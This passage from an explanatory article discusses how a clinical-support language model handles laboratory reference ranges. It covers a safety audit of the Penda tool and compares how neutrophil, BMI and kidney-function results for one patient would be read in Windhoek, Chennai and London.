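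### Reference values in the Penda records

None of the Penda studies systematically tested which reference intervals the model applied. The published instructions contain no normal ranges for blood tests, so the model had to rely on its training unless the record included the laboratory's own range. In one published example, a two-year-old had a haemoglobin of 9.9 grams per decilitre and very small red cells, and the model correctly warned of anaemia, which the clinician had not recorded. Both results were clearly abnormal, so this was an easier test than a neutrophil count of 1,400 would be.

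An audit of an earlier version found a few errors of this kind. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The model's advice fully or mostly matched local guidelines in 99% of them, but 115 responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, and clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67 cases.

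In eight records, the model misread a clinical measurement. One response flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although slightly lower readings are normal at Nairobi's altitude. Naming Kenya in the prompt would not be enough to prevent this mistake, because Kilifi is also in Kenya but close to sea level.

The reviewers found only eight errors in 1,469 records, which is reassuring, but they could count only the errors they recognized. If a doctor and a model both use 1,500 per microliter as the lower limit for neutrophils, the doctor will not notice when the model wrongly labels a healthy Duffy-null patient as neutropenic.

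A clinic could put the laboratory's own reference interval beside each result in the prompt. This would make the model's standard visible, and the tests with supplied guidelines suggest that the model would usually follow the interval. It would probably also follow an unsuitable one, such as a lower limit of 2,000 for neutrophils, which is too high for a Duffy-null patient.

### One patient in three cities

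Suppose a doctor asks a language model whether these results are normal for a 50-year-old man who feels well: a neutrophil count of 1,400 per microlitre, a BMI of 24 and a creatinine of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre. Doctors in Windhoek, Chennai and London could all send this question in English, so the language would not reveal the country.

| | Windhoek | Chennai | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrophils | Low, unless he is Duffy-null | Low, and the Duffy-null type is an unlikely cause | Low, unless he is Duffy-null |
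| BMI | Healthy weight by international limits | At least stage 1 obesity by the 2025 Indian definition | Healthy weight or overweight, depending on his family background |
| Estimated GFR | About 70–74, but possibly too high | 74 by the 2021 equation, 59 by an Indian version of EKFC | About 70–74 |

In all three cities, a good answer would include questions about earlier blood counts, recent infections and medicines, because a new fall in neutrophils is more worrying than a count that has been stable for years. It would also leave the race factor out of the kidney function estimate and include the names of the BMI guideline and kidney equation used.

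For the man in Windhoek, the answer should recommend a Duffy test if his status is unknown, since living in Namibia does not establish that he is Duffy-null. For the kidney result, it should include questions about HIV and muscle loss and a note that the estimate is uncertain.

**In Chennai**, the man's neutrophil count needs a repeat test and a search for another cause. The answer should suggest measuring his waist and blood glucose, and explain that his weight is healthy by international guidelines. Because his two kidney estimates fall on either side of 60, the answer should also include questions about whether he is vegetarian and how the laboratory measured creatinine, and suggest a cystatin C test if he can get one.

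**In London**, a model can tell from the city which guidelines apply, but little about the man. It should ask about his family background before naming a BMI category, but recommend a Duffy test whatever his ethnicity. A London laboratory would normally report his creatinine as 106 micromoles per litre, so the units in the question could wrongly suggest that he lives elsewhere.

A model that asked all these questions before answering would be tiresome to use, and Penda found that clinicians began to ignore its tool when it raised too many warnings. The model could ask only for the city, the man's family background and his Duffy status, and give a conditional answer if the doctor does not know. Researchers could turn the case into a test by having doctors in each city write down in advance the points an answer must include, then asking the model the question many times with and without the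 city's name.
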